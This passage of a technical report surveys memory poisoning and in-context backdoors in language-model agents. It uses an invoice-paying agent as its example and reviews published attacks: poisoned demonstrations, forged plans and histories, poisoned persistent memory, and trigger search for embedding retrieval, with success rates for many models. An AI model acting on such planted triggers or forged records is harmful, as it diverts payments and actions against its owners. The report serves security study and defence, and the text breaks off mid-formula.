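# Memory poisoning of language-model agents: in-context backdoors compared with backdoors in the weights

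## Agents, context, memory and backdoors: the basic ideas

A backdoor in an AI system is a hidden rule that makes the system do something an attacker chose when a particular cue appears. The rest of the time, the system behaves as its owner expects. In a chatbot, the direct damage is usually limited to a bad answer, because a chatbot can only produce text. An agent, meaning a language model that can also use tools, might send money to the wrong account or email a password to someone.

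An attacker can plant such a rule in an agent in two ways. One is to corrupt the text the agent reads while it works, which may be examples of earlier actions, the record of the current session, or notes from previous sessions. The other is to train the rule into the model itself. The log of the agent's actions may look the same either way, but the two attacks differ in who could have carried them out and how they can be repaired.

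### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or pay a bill by itself. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools that do those things. It assembles the model's input and holds the permissions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, also counts managing credentials, approvals and memory among the harness's jobs. The model and harness together make up the agent.

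Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same cycle for Claude Code. Without the product details it runs as follows:

1. A request arrives, from a person or from another program.
2. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. It joins together the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), descriptions of the available tools, the history so far and the new request.
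3. The model reads the context and produces output. Sometimes that is a final answer, and the loop ends. Otherwise it is a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
4. The harness checks the call against its permissions and, if they allow it, runs the tool.
5. The harness appends the call and its result to the context and sends the whole thing back to the model, which is step 3 again.

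The model itself retains no memory between passes. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new input begins with the entire previous input and ends with the latest tool call and its result. In a session of forty passes, the model therefore reads the result of its first tool call thirty-nine times. A false record that enters early can affect many later passes without further action by the attacker. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this. With a GPT model inside the agent, triggers planted in retrieved memories persisted across later steps in about 78% of attacks, and triggers planted in tool results did so in about 60%.

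The context reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens (word fragments turned into numbers). The harness labels its passages. In OpenAI's interface the labels are system, developer, user and assistant, in decreasing order of authority. But Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that nothing in the structure of the sequence separates instructions from data, so the model can treat a line in a web page or tool result as an instruction if it resembles one. They add that when a context contains text from several sources, the model cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from.

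Permission checks are ordinary code that runs outside the context, so a check that blocks a payment blocks it regardless of what the model has read.

### Weights, context and persistent memory

A model's weights are the billions of numbers inside it that are set during training. In an ordinary deployment they then stay fixed, and every session that uses the same copy of the model runs on the same weights. A rule stored in the weights is therefore present in each session before the model receives any input.

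Each session, meaning one continuous run of the agent, has its own context. According to Anthropic, instructions, tool definitions, conversation, tool inputs and tool outputs accumulate in the context across turns. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so when a session approaches that limit, the harness "compacts" the history by replacing older material with a summary.

A model's context can contain instructions and also demonstrations, which are worked examples such as a past request together with the tool call that answered it. Models tend to continue the pattern they find in demonstrations, an ability that researchers call in-context learning, and this requires no change to the weights. Developers use this ability deliberately by retrieving records of similar past jobs and adding them to the context. A long session also produces demonstrations unintentionally, since every completed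 job is an example of how to do one.

Persistent memory is a store outside the model that the agent writes to in one session and reads from in a later one. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the store is a directory of files. The model issues a call to read or write a file, and the developer's application carries it out. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic's interface also adds an instruction for the model to look through the directory before doing anything else. Claude Code uses a different arrangement, described in Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Each session starts with a fresh context, into which the harness loads instruction files that people wrote and the opening part of the notes the model wrote for itself. The page describes both the files and the notes as context, not enforced configuration.

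Dash and colleagues describe persistent memory as having three parts: a store *S*, a write function *W* that turns context into a change to the store, and a retrieval function *R* that selects entries from the store to answer a query. An attacker must get hostile content through *W* and then have *R* retrieve it at a useful moment, because an entry that is never retrieved has no effect. Although behaviour can originate in the weights, the context or memory, memory acts only by adding text to the context, so the model produces its output from the weights and the context alone.

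### An agent that pays invoices

As a running example, suppose a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has a payment tool that takes a supplier's name, an amount and an account number. Today's session already contains six payment calls, each with the request that prompted it and a confirmation that the payment went through.

In four of the six precedents, the request is plain and the money went to the account the firm has on file. In the other two, which are false, the request contains an odd word that doesn't belong in an invoice, and the money went to a different account. The session contains no instruction to treat that word specially.

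If a seventh request lacks the odd word, it resembles the four legitimate payments, and the model should use the account on file. If it contains the word, it most closely resembles the two false ones, and a model that imitates its demonstrations may fill in the attacker's account number. Experiments are needed to measure how often real models do this.

The firm could lose the same money even if all six past payments in the session were honest. Someone could have earlier trained the model further on examples that pair the odd word with the attacker's account. When the seventh request contained the word, the model would send the payment to that account. Alternatively, the six calls, two of them false, could be stored in persistent memory, and the harness could fetch them each morning as examples of how the firm prefers to pay. This attack works like the one within a single session, except that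 closing the session does not end it.

### What makes it a backdoor

All three versions of the theft meet the usual definition of a backdoor. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that shows the behaviour the attacker specified when a predefined trigger appears in the input, and behaves normally otherwise. Here the trigger is the odd word, and the specified behaviour is the payment to the attacker's account.

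The second condition is the main reason a backdoor is harmful, because it makes the backdoor hard to detect. An agent that misdirected every payment would be caught as soon as an unpaid supplier complained. One that misdirects only payments whose request contains a word nobody at the firm ever uses will pass any test the firm is likely to write. Researchers therefore report two numbers, both of which must be high for a backdoor to work. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the agent performs the hidden action, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered tasks that it still does correctly.

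Matsuoka writes the definition as a formula that covers the agent as a whole. With *s* as shorthand for the agent's situation, which has the four parts *x*, *e*, *m* and *h*, it reads:

$$
p_{\theta}(a \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\
p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0
\end{cases}
\qquad \text{where } s = (x, e, m, h)
$$

The left side is the probability that the agent takes a certain action, given everything to the right of the upright bar. The symbols mean the following:

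- *a* is the action or output, for instance a payment call with a particular account number.
- *θ* (theta) stands for the model's weights.
- *x* is the current input in the conversation, here the request to pay an invoice.
- *e* is the state of the environment as the agent meets it, such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents.
- *m* is persistent memory or stored configuration.
- *h* is the state of the harness and the policy it applies.
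- *T* is the trigger, written as a yes-or-no test on *x*, *e*, *m* and *h*. It equals 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent.
- *p*<sub>mal</sub> and *p*<sub>benign</sub> are two ways of behaving, the malicious one and the normal one. Each assigns a probability to every possible action.

So the system behaves one way when the test returns 1 and another way when it returns 0. According to Matsuoka, the attacker wants the malicious behaviour to succeed in the first case, the system to remain useful in the second, and few accidental activations. An unusual word helps prevent accidental activations because honest requests will almost never contain it.

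The formula is a simplification, because a real agent follows the hidden rule in only some of the triggered trials, which is why researchers measure a success rate. But it is accurate in one important way: *T* takes four arguments, and the user's message is only one of them. In *SilentCall* (2026), an experiment on a backdoor trained into the weights, the trigger is the date that the system supplies to the model. Matsuoka adds other triggers, such as the name of a connected tool, the agent's permissions, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. A tester who types suspicious phrases into a chat window would find none of these, and a model that looks clean in one harness may still follow a hidden rule in another.

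The same letters also show how the versions of the theft differ. The session's history has no letter of its own, but past tool calls fit most naturally under *e*. In the poisoned session, *T* equals 1 only if the odd word is in *x* and the false payments are in *e*. With the retrained model, the word in *x* is enough, even if the history is clean. Someone who sees only the actions can't use the formula to tell which case they are looking at. Matsuoka likewise notes that a backdoor in the weights encodes the conditional rule mainly in *θ*, while content in *m*, *e* or *h* can produce the same mapping without changing the weights.

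### What people mean by "backdoor"

Researchers disagree about whether the poisoned session counts as a backdoor. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) placed poisoned examples of plans in an agent's system prompt, added a trigger to the user's request, and called the result a "training-free backdoor attack". *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) also has a category for backdoors without fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and Wang and colleagues divide the field into training-time and test-time backdoors. *ConfGuard* (2025), however, describes backdoor attacks as "typically training-time attacks" that manipulate the training process.

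Titles don't reliably show which kind of backdoor a paper is about either, so a search for one kind will also turn up papers on the other. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) is about fine-tuning a backdoor into the weights. The backdoor activates when someone later uses the model with examples in its context. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), whose subtitle is "Backdoor Attacks for In-context Learning", is about poisoning the examples themselves.

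Matsuoka distinguishes injections from backdoors by how long the content lasts. A malicious example that exists only in a single context is "a transient run-time injection, not a durable backdoor". It becomes a dormant implant once it is stored in memory, a summary, a startup file or an installed skill and loaded again. Matsuoka counts an implant as durable if its rule survives clearing the current context. If the implant is also concealed and conditional, Matsuoka accepts the phrase "contextual backdoor", provided the speaker always says where the rule is.

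Under a broad definition of "backdoor", a report that a model "has a backdoor" may lead people to search the weights or accuse the developer when the cause is six lines in a log. A strict definition avoids this confusion. The argument for the broad definition is that the person who loses the money cannot tell the difference, because in both cases the two conditions hold within the session, the tests pass, and the payment goes to the wrong place.

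Duration is also an imperfect criterion because it depends on the harness. Anthropic notes that resuming a session restores its full context. The same text of the firm's six payment calls would therefore be transient if its staff open a new session every morning, and durable if they keep resuming the old one. The attack in Wang and colleagues' paper is hard to classify for a different reason. It alters the chat template, a small program packaged with a model's files that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The altered template inserts a hidden rule into the system prompt of every conversation. The weights are clean, but the rule comes with the download, and clearing the context does not remove it.

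Location is a more consistent basis for classifying backdoors, so this report names them by where the hidden rule is. An *in-context backdoor* is a hidden rule, contained in the context's text, that links a trigger to an action without changing the model's weights. The rule can be in the poisoned session, the poisoned memory once the harness has loaded it, or the doctored template. A *weight-level backdoor* is such a rule stored in the model's parameters. This report uses "durable" in Matsuoka's sense, and calls an in-context backdoor durable only when something outside the current context will restore it.

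*Memory poisoning* means placing false or hostile content in an agent's session history or persistent memory to steer its later actions. Dash and colleagues use the term only for persistent memory. Memory poisoning doesn't always produce a backdoor. For example, a false note saying that a supplier has changed banks would divert every payment meant for that supplier without needing a trigger word, and someone would probably notice at the end of the month.

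### Ordinary prompt injection

The most familiar attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets the model to treat hostile text as an instruction. *SEAL* (2026) separates a direct form, where the attacker controls the user's request, from an indirect form, where the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will encounter while working. For the invoice agent, the indirect form would be an instruction in a supplier's PDF to pay some other account. The agent would make the payment after reading the PDF, without needing a later trigger.

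*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) notes that studies of prompt injection mostly look at the current task, while backdoors tie a trigger to poisoned data or memory and act in later interactions. Dash and colleagues point out that an injected instruction has to be in the active context each time it is to work, whereas an attacker can poison a persistent memory with one successful write.

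The poisoned payment history also differs from a typical injection in its wording, because it contains no command. A filter that looks for imperative sentences, or for phrases telling the model to disregard its instructions, would not flag the six routine payment records.

Still, the categories overlap, and *SEAL* lists retrieved memories among the places where an indirect injection can hide. "Prompt injection" mostly describes how hostile text influences the model, and "backdoor" describes a conditional pattern in the agent's later behaviour, so one attack can be both. For example, a line in a supplier's PDF could get the agent to save two false payment records to its own memory and then finish processing the invoice correctly. The injection would be over within a minute, but the records would stay in memory until a request containing the trigger word retrieved them.

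## How poisoned examples in a session create a backdoor in tool calls

The invoice theft works only if the model imitates the two false payment records when the odd word appears again. That depends on how strongly a model follows the examples in its context and how many it needs to see before it imitates them.

### Why a model imitates its examples

A language model produces text by predicting the next token from the text already in its context. If six payment calls in a log use the same date format, the model will probably use it in the seventh. This kind of in-context learning is the only model ability that an in-context backdoor requires.

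Researchers have traced part of in-context learning to attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the context to the current one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, explains the best-known case with the sequence A B C A B. The likely next letter is C, because C followed B the first time. In a small two-layer model, two kinds of head together predict C. Heads in the first layer attach to each token a record of the token before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". An induction head in the second layer then matches the current token, B, to that record and copies C. Disabling induction heads in such a model damages its in-context learning. According to the survey, the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

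Induction heads are only part of the explanation, even in small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. But in Pythia-70M, switching off the top induction head had an effect of 1.41 on a score for in-context copying, compared with 2.16 for the MLP block (the part that processes each position separately) in the same layer.

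The seventh request may name a different supplier and amount, so literal copying could not produce the theft. The model has to match the request to the past requests it most resembles. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a mechanism of this kind for simple labels. In the study, three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters received up to twelve demonstrations that sorted items into two classes. Certain heads then acted as "induction heads keyed on a class", which retrieve a label by matching on class instead of on an exact token. If tool calls work similarly, the odd word makes the seventh request match the two false payments, and the model takes the account number from those. This is an extrapolation, because the study tested base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) on labels, not agents on payments.

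*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) lists rival accounts of in-context learning. One is that it is an implicit form of the gradient descent used in training. Another is that it is a form of learning from error, which this account connects to a pattern in which rare items influence behaviour more than frequent ones. If the second account is right, two strange payments among six might influence the agent disproportionately.

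### How many examples a rule needs

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why two or three examples might be enough. Real models don't explicitly compute anything like this.

Compare two hypotheses about the firm's payments. Under the first, there is a hidden rule: when a request contains the odd word, the money goes to the other account 90% of the time. Under the second, there is no rule, and such a payment goes to the other account only 9% of the time, for some innocent reason such as a supplier changing banks. Each false record is then ten times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Suppose the odds before reading any records are 1 to 99 against the rule. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after *n* false records are

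$$
\frac{P(\text{rule} \mid n)}{P(\text{no rule} \mid n)} = \frac{1}{99} \times 10^{\,n}
$$

The last column of the table adds one contradicting record, a past request that contained the odd word but that the agent still paid to the account on file.

| False records | Odds of the rule | Probability of the rule | Probability after one contradicting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 0.1% |
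| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% | 53% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 99 | 99% | 92% |

The contradicting record has a probability of 10% if the rule exists and 91% if it doesn't, so it divides the odds that the rule exists by about nine and nearly cancels the effect of one false record. If the rule had no exceptions, a single contradicting record would refute it.

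The four honest payments in the session don't change these odds, and neither would four hundred. Their requests don't contain the odd word, so both hypotheses predict that the money goes to the account on file. A long clean history is therefore less protection than it seems. Records of honest payments whose requests contain the word would help, but the firm is unlikely to have any because nobody there uses it.

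Records of honest payments can even help the attacker, because they rule out a third hypothesis, that all payments now go to the new account. They show that the exception applies only when the word is present, which makes the pattern a backdoor rather than a general error.

The model's predictions also have to be turned into an action. If the software always picks the most likely output, behaviour can change abruptly when the predicted probability of an output passes one half. The third false record might then have a large effect and the fifth almost none. But the calculation treats every record as independent evidence, which copies of the same forged record are not. Experiments are needed to find out how real models respond.

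### Early experiments: classifiers, reasoning and robots

The first experiments used models now several generations old. In 2024, *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* introduced an attack called ICLAttack, in which every poisoned example has a correct label. Suppose the task is to label film reviews positive or negative. The attacker adds a bland sentence to some of the negative examples and keeps their labels, so a person who checks the labels finds no mistake. But the sentence now appears only with the label "negative". When the attacker adds it to a positive review, the model tends to label that review negative.

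A second version leaves the reviews alone and changes the template, the short phrase that introduces the label. The changed phrase appears in some negative examples and in the final query. The user's text needs no trigger, because whoever controls the template supplies it.

The experiments covered three classification datasets and models from 1.3 billion to 180 billion parameters. The attack success rate averaged 95.0% across the OPT models. On film reviews, OPT-6.7B followed the hidden rule in 99.8% of trials with poisoned examples, and its clean accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 91.2% without the attack. For Falcon-180B, the largest model, the success rate was 87% with poisoned examples and 81% with poisoned templates.

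The attack's success rate rose quickly with the number of poisoned examples and stayed above 90% once there were more than four. The table shows a similarly steep rise at a slightly lower count. Success also depended on the trigger's position. With OPT-6.7B, the attack succeeded in 99.8% of trials when the trigger sentence came at the end of the examples and the query, in 36.2% when it came at the beginning, and in 19.8% when its position was random. The highest success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can choose exactly where the trigger goes.

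The poisoned records in the invoice example can also be true, like correctly labeled examples in classification. Suppose the attacker is a genuine supplier who puts the trigger word in every invoice and receives every payment properly. A model might still associate the account with the word instead of the supplier, and send someone else's payment there when the word appears in another request. ICLAttack tested only classification, so it gives no rate for this mistake in agents.

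*BadChain* (2024) applied the attack to models that reason step by step. Its poisoned demonstrations add a false reasoning step that changes the final answer when the trigger is present. These demonstrations show the model how to get from the trigger to the wrong answer, so it no longer has to infer the connection from the answers alone. The attacker needs no access to the training data or to details of the model. *BadChain* reported that the attack worked with two prompting strategies and four models on six reasoning benchmarks, and that two defences did not stop it.

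Feng and colleagues later ran BadChain inside agents, with models from 2025. The results varied so much by task that one kind of task is not enough to judge any of these models safe or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed the hidden action in 1% of triggered coding tasks, 17% of question-answering tasks and 14% of driving tasks, but in 97% of web tasks. GPT-5-mini's rates were 51% for coding, 24% for question answering and 44% for driving. On web tasks, Gemini 3 Flash reached 99%, while GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model stayed at 0%.

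In the web tests with Claude, the agent also passed the ordinary check for task success in 98% of the triggered runs. Most of these runs must therefore have counted as successes even though the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

In the same year as *BadChain*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, applied poisoned examples to robots. In the systems they attacked, a language model reads an instruction such as "microwave the bread" and writes a short program, which the robot then runs. The attack has two triggers:

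1. The model reads eight demonstrations, each an instruction with a program. Half are poisoned: their instructions contain a word from a chosen group, and their programs call a function that the attacker has supplied under a harmless name.
2. When a user's instruction contains a word from the group, the model writes a program that calls this function.
3. The function behaves normally until the robot's camera detects a particular object. Then it performs the hidden action, such as throwing the object away.

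When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the programs, the attack succeeded in 82.5% of trials on simulated household tasks, 83.3% on object manipulation, and between 87% and 93% on four kinds of visual reasoning and image tasks. The household agent's success rate on ordinary tasks was already low without the attack, at 0.18, and fell to 0.16 with it, so the small drop is weak evidence that the attack preserves performance.

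Liu and colleagues also counted false activations, meaning defective programs that the model wrote when the instruction contained no trigger word. Their attack produced these in 7.5% of household trials, against 40% for an adapted version of ICLAttack. Increasing the number of poisoned demonstrations from one of eight to all eight raised both the success rate and the rate of false activations. This fits the point about honest payments, since fewer clean examples give the model less evidence of when not to follow the rule.

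Two or three poisoned examples can install a rule, but they may need to be carefully written. Liu and colleagues used one language model to judge the poisoned examples and others to rewrite them over twenty rounds. On one visual reasoning task, the rewritten examples had a success rate of 90.5%, compared with 20.6% for examples drawn at random from the original pool.

### Poisoned plans in thirteen models

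The early test closest to the invoice agent is the Plan-of-Thought backdoor in Agent Security Bench, the 2024 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Each demonstration in the system prompt contains a task, the steps of a plan and the resulting action. The attacker adds a step that leads to the attacker's own tool. When a request contains the trigger phrase, the agent should add the same step and call the same tool.

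Zhang and colleagues tested five agents, including a medical adviser and a system administrator. Each agent had two demonstration tasks and was tested on different ones. The table shows the share of triggered trials in which the agent used the attacker's tool, and the share of ordinary tasks it completed with and without the poisoned demonstrations.

| Model | Attack success | Ordinary tasks, no attack | Ordinary tasks, poisoned demonstrations |
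|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.00% | 79.00% | 77.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.50% | 50.00% | 64.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.75% | 21.25% | 32.00% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.75% | 4.00% | 2.25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.00% | 66.50% | 59.00% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.50% | 31.50% | 37.75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.75% | 10.75% | 21.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.50% | 1.50% | 4.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.00% | 0.75% | 2.75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.50% | 100.00% | 90.75% |
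| Qwen2 7B | 12.25% | 9.75% | 8.50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.25% | 8.00% | 17.25% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.75% | 0.00% | 1.00% |
| Average | 42.12% | 29.46% | 32.21% |

The GPT-4o results are the clearest evidence that two demonstrations can be enough to create a backdoor. Each of five triggers worked on the model in at least 99.75% of trials. The 42% average across models is less informative because the models behaved very differently.

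Zhang and colleagues suggest that more advanced models may be more susceptible. A model that learns better from good examples should also learn better from bad ones. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every ordinary task when it wasn't under attack and followed the hidden rule in only 17.5% of trials, so ability alone doesn't determine how susceptible a model is.

The clean results need some care because seven of the thirteen models completed fewer than 11% of ordinary tasks even without an attack, so they had little performance to lose. Zhang and colleagues also define the last column inconsistently. In their list of metrics, it covers requests without the trigger, but in their appendix, it covers requests with the trigger. The first definition fits their stated aim that the agent should behave normally on clean requests.

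On that reading, eight of the thirteen models did better on ordinary tasks with the poisoned demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations also serve as examples of good planning. An owner who compared the agent before and after might think the new prompt was an improvement and keep it.

### Misleading records without an attacker

Agents copy bad examples even when nobody planted them. A long session accumulates failed calls, old identifiers and records about other customers. *When History Lies* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContextPollute-Bench, a test that measures how much damage such records do.

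The test cases are built from conversations between customers and airline or shop assistants, and each has three versions. The original version keeps the real history. The polluted version adds a plausible but misleading record, such as a past call that used the wrong name for a field. The third version, called the Oracle State, replaces the history with a short, reliable summary of the facts. The instructions, tools, latest request and correct next action are the same in all three, so if a model gets the original right and the polluted version wrong, the added record is the likely cause. The models always chose their most likely output, so chance had little effect on the results.

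After the misleading record was added, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, got 32.1% of its previously correct decisions wrong. The figure was 29.4% when the right action was a tool call and 40.5% when it was to answer without one. Wu and colleagues also found that when the added record used a different format for a value, the model reproduced that format in 65.8% of cases. It might have used some of these formats anyway, since they were plausible. When the record showed the right tool applied to the wrong target, the model copied the wrong target in 34.8% of cases. For the invoice agent, copying the target would mean paying the wrong account because of a single misleading call, with no trigger.

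The 32.1% figure is for the smallest model and doesn't describe agents in general. Wu and colleagues compared the models using a balanced score, which averages two rates: how often a model makes a completely correct call when it should make one, and how often it makes no call when it shouldn't make one.

| Model | Polluted history | Original history | Reliable summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.2% | 67.1% | 74.5% |
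| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 84.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 71.7% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.9% | 58.3% | 66.1% |

Wu and colleagues point out that the reliable summary's advantage remains large in the 32-billion-parameter model. Part of that advantage comes from the summary being short and clear, since it also beats the original history. The difference between the polluted and original histories is therefore a better measure of the harm done by the misleading record. It is 20 points for the smallest Qwen model, 15 for the middle one and 6 for the largest. It is about 1 point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also scored poorly on the original history. On this evidence, larger Qwen models resist a single misleading record much better, though not completely.

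Wu and colleagues instructed Qwen3-1.7B in the prompt to ignore failed or irrelevant history, but its score rose only from 47.2% to 48.5%. The model needs to work out which records no longer apply, and a general warning doesn't identify them.

Training worked much better. The method, Oracle-OPD, uses two models. The student reads the polluted history and writes an output. The teacher reads the reliable summary instead, and at each token of the student's output it supplies its own probabilities for what should come next. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

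$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_p, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{T}(\cdot \mid x_o, y_{<t})\Big)\right]
$$

*y* is the student's output and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the part of it before token *t*. The polluted history is *x*<sub>p</sub> and the reliable summary is *x*<sub>o</sub>. The two *π* terms are the next-token probabilities of the student and the teacher, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart they are. After training, the student runs without the teacher, using the ordinary history.

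This raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on polluted histories from 47.2% to 87.0%, or to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The model copied the wrong target in 1.0% of cases, down from 34.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reached 66.3%, because it made the model call its tools too rarely. The trained student also did better on the original, unpolluted histories, so it had not simply learned to disregard earlier turns.

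Oracle-OPD is a promising remedy for stale records, but it requires access to the weights and may not stop a backdoor. Wu and colleagues trained and tested on the same eleven kinds of misleading record, none of which depended on a trigger. A student trained this way might still follow a conditional rule that two consistent, successful payments appear to support.

### Forged plans and forged work records

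An attacker who can edit a session can alter the agent's plan or stored history without relying on examples. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) changed the stored context of two agents that browse the web for a user. Agent-E has a planner that breaks the task into steps and consults the plan again after each one. Their attack, plan injection, adds steps to this plan. Browser-use has no separate planner, so they altered its stored history instead. Both agents ran on GPT-4o.

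An added step unrelated to the user's task usually failed against Agent-E, and attempts to leak private data this way never succeeded. A step related to the task worked in 35.6% of trials, and a chain of plausible steps from the user's goal to the attacker's worked in 53.3%. The kind of task mattered even more. Related steps changed the agent's stated opinion in 94.7% of trials but made it give a false answer to a factual question in only 18.7%. The agent seems to have some protection when it can check a fact on the web, and may have less when the fact, such as an account number, exists only in the firm's own records.

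Patlan and colleagues then compared plan injection with ordinary prompt injection on 45 browsing tasks. Without defences, both leaked private data in more than 80% of trials. The researchers then added safety rules to the system prompt and enclosed web content in markers that identified it as data. These defences made prompt injection much less successful, but plan injection still succeeded in 46% of trials with Agent-E and up to 63% with Browser-use. This is probably because the markers enclose only material from outside, while a forged plan appears where the agent's own plan would normally be.

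Forged records also mislead newer models. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Show-Up Attack*, studied systems in which a supervisor agent hands out work to nine subagents, such as one for messages and one for payments. One malicious subagent tries to get included in tasks outside its job. In the simplest version, it only claims that its role has grown. In another version, history forgery, it also supplies false records of having handled such tasks before. Each session contained one attack, followed by two to four ordinary tasks.

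With Gemini 3.6 Flash in every role, the bare claim succeeded in 16% of the later tasks and the forged history in 99%. The rates were 1% and 53% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 16% and 63% for Qwen3.8-Flash. The difference was smaller for Kimi-K3, at 52% and 69%, and almost absent for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 83% and 85%. GLM-5.3 was more likely to accept the bare claim than the forged history. False precedents can therefore be very persuasive, but some supervisors accept the claim without them.

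Neither plan injection nor the show-up attack is strictly a backdoor, because neither depends on a secret trigger. In the show-up experiments, "success" also includes cases where the supervisor only consulted the malicious subagent before assigning the work. The two attacks add to the older experiments evidence that an agent tends to trust an account of its own past, even when the account is false and was written by another party.

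### Who can write to a session

The early experiments gave the attacker extensive access. ICLAttack assumes that the attacker controls the whole deployment, including the examples, and that users can only submit queries. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker writes part of the system prompt and also adds the trigger to the user's request. Zhang and colleagues justify the access to the system prompt by pointing out that firms hire outside specialists, or use third-party tools, to write their prompts. They suggest that a dishonest prompt service, or someone who intercepts the request on its way to the model, could add the trigger.

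An attacker's access to the session history depends on where the harness stores it. Chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude keep conversations on their own servers, which, according to Patlan and colleagues, largely prevents outsiders from altering them. Agents often store their context on the user's device or with another company. Patlan and colleagues say attackers could reach it through unprotected files on the device, the cloud service that stores it, or a compromised browser extension or plugin. They also cite a database containing chat contexts and access keys that belonged to the AI company DeepSeek and that researchers found open to the public in 2025. That case shows how badly a firm can protect its session records, although being able to read a record does not mean being able to change it. If the stored context is kept after the session ends, a single change can affect later sessions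 too.

The malicious subagent in *The Show-Up Attack* could not edit the supervisor's memory or permissions. Instead, it put the false records in its own messages, which it was allowed to send. Any system that adds reports from other agents to its context lets those agents add their own accounts of past events, which may be false.

An attacker can easily get the odd word to the invoice agent, because suppliers write their own invoices. Planting the false precedents is harder, because the harness itself records payment calls and confirmations. To forge them, an outsider has to gain access to the stored session, supply the firm's prompt, or control another agent whose reports the invoice agent reads.

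## How poisoned content survives from one session to the next

Even if an outsider cannot edit the invoice agent's session log, they can still get text into its persistent memory, because software fills that memory from what the agent has read and done. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, the memory system writes once after each session and retrieves once before the next. The attacker can only plant text in a tool result that the agent reads early on, and cannot change the user's requests, the system prompt or later tool results. If the memory system stores the planted text, that text can reappear in sessions that the attacker never touches.

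A false payment record has to get through four steps before it costs the firm money. The memory system has to write it to the store. The record has to keep its meaning while the system extracts facts from it and rewords them. The system has to retrieve it for a later request, and the model then has to act on it. The chance of the theft is the product of four probabilities, each counted only among the cases that got through the step before:

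$$
P(\text{theft}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{intact} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{intact}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})
$$

If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the theft succeeds only 41% of the time. Abstracts often report the rate for a single step, so it helps to check which step a number covers.

Retrieval is the third step in a record's life, but it is the easiest to start with because the later attacks build on an earlier attack's method for getting poisoned records retrieved.

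### Being retrieved

Many memory systems find records by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The system treats each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and measures the angle between two arrows:

$$
\text{sim}(q, k) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(k) \rVert}
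$$

*E*(*q*) is the embedding of the new request, and *E*(*k*) is the embedding of a stored request. The similarity score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system retrieves the few records with the highest scores.

This is an obstacle for the invoice thief, because one odd word hardly changes the meaning of a long request. Suppose a request containing the word scores 0.90 against the false payment records and 0.92 against dozens of honest ones. If the system retrieves the three highest-scoring records, all three will be honest, and the false precedents will not reach the model.

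In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) used a computer to search for a trigger, a short string that would move any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The requests in the poisoned records contain the same string, so they lie in that region too and become the nearest neighbours of any triggered request. Requests without the string stay among the unpoisoned records.

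The search looks for the trigger *x* that solves

$$
\min_x \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}(x) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cpt}}(x)
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{tar}}(x) \le \eta_{\text{tar}}, \;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}}(x) \le \eta_{\text{coh}}
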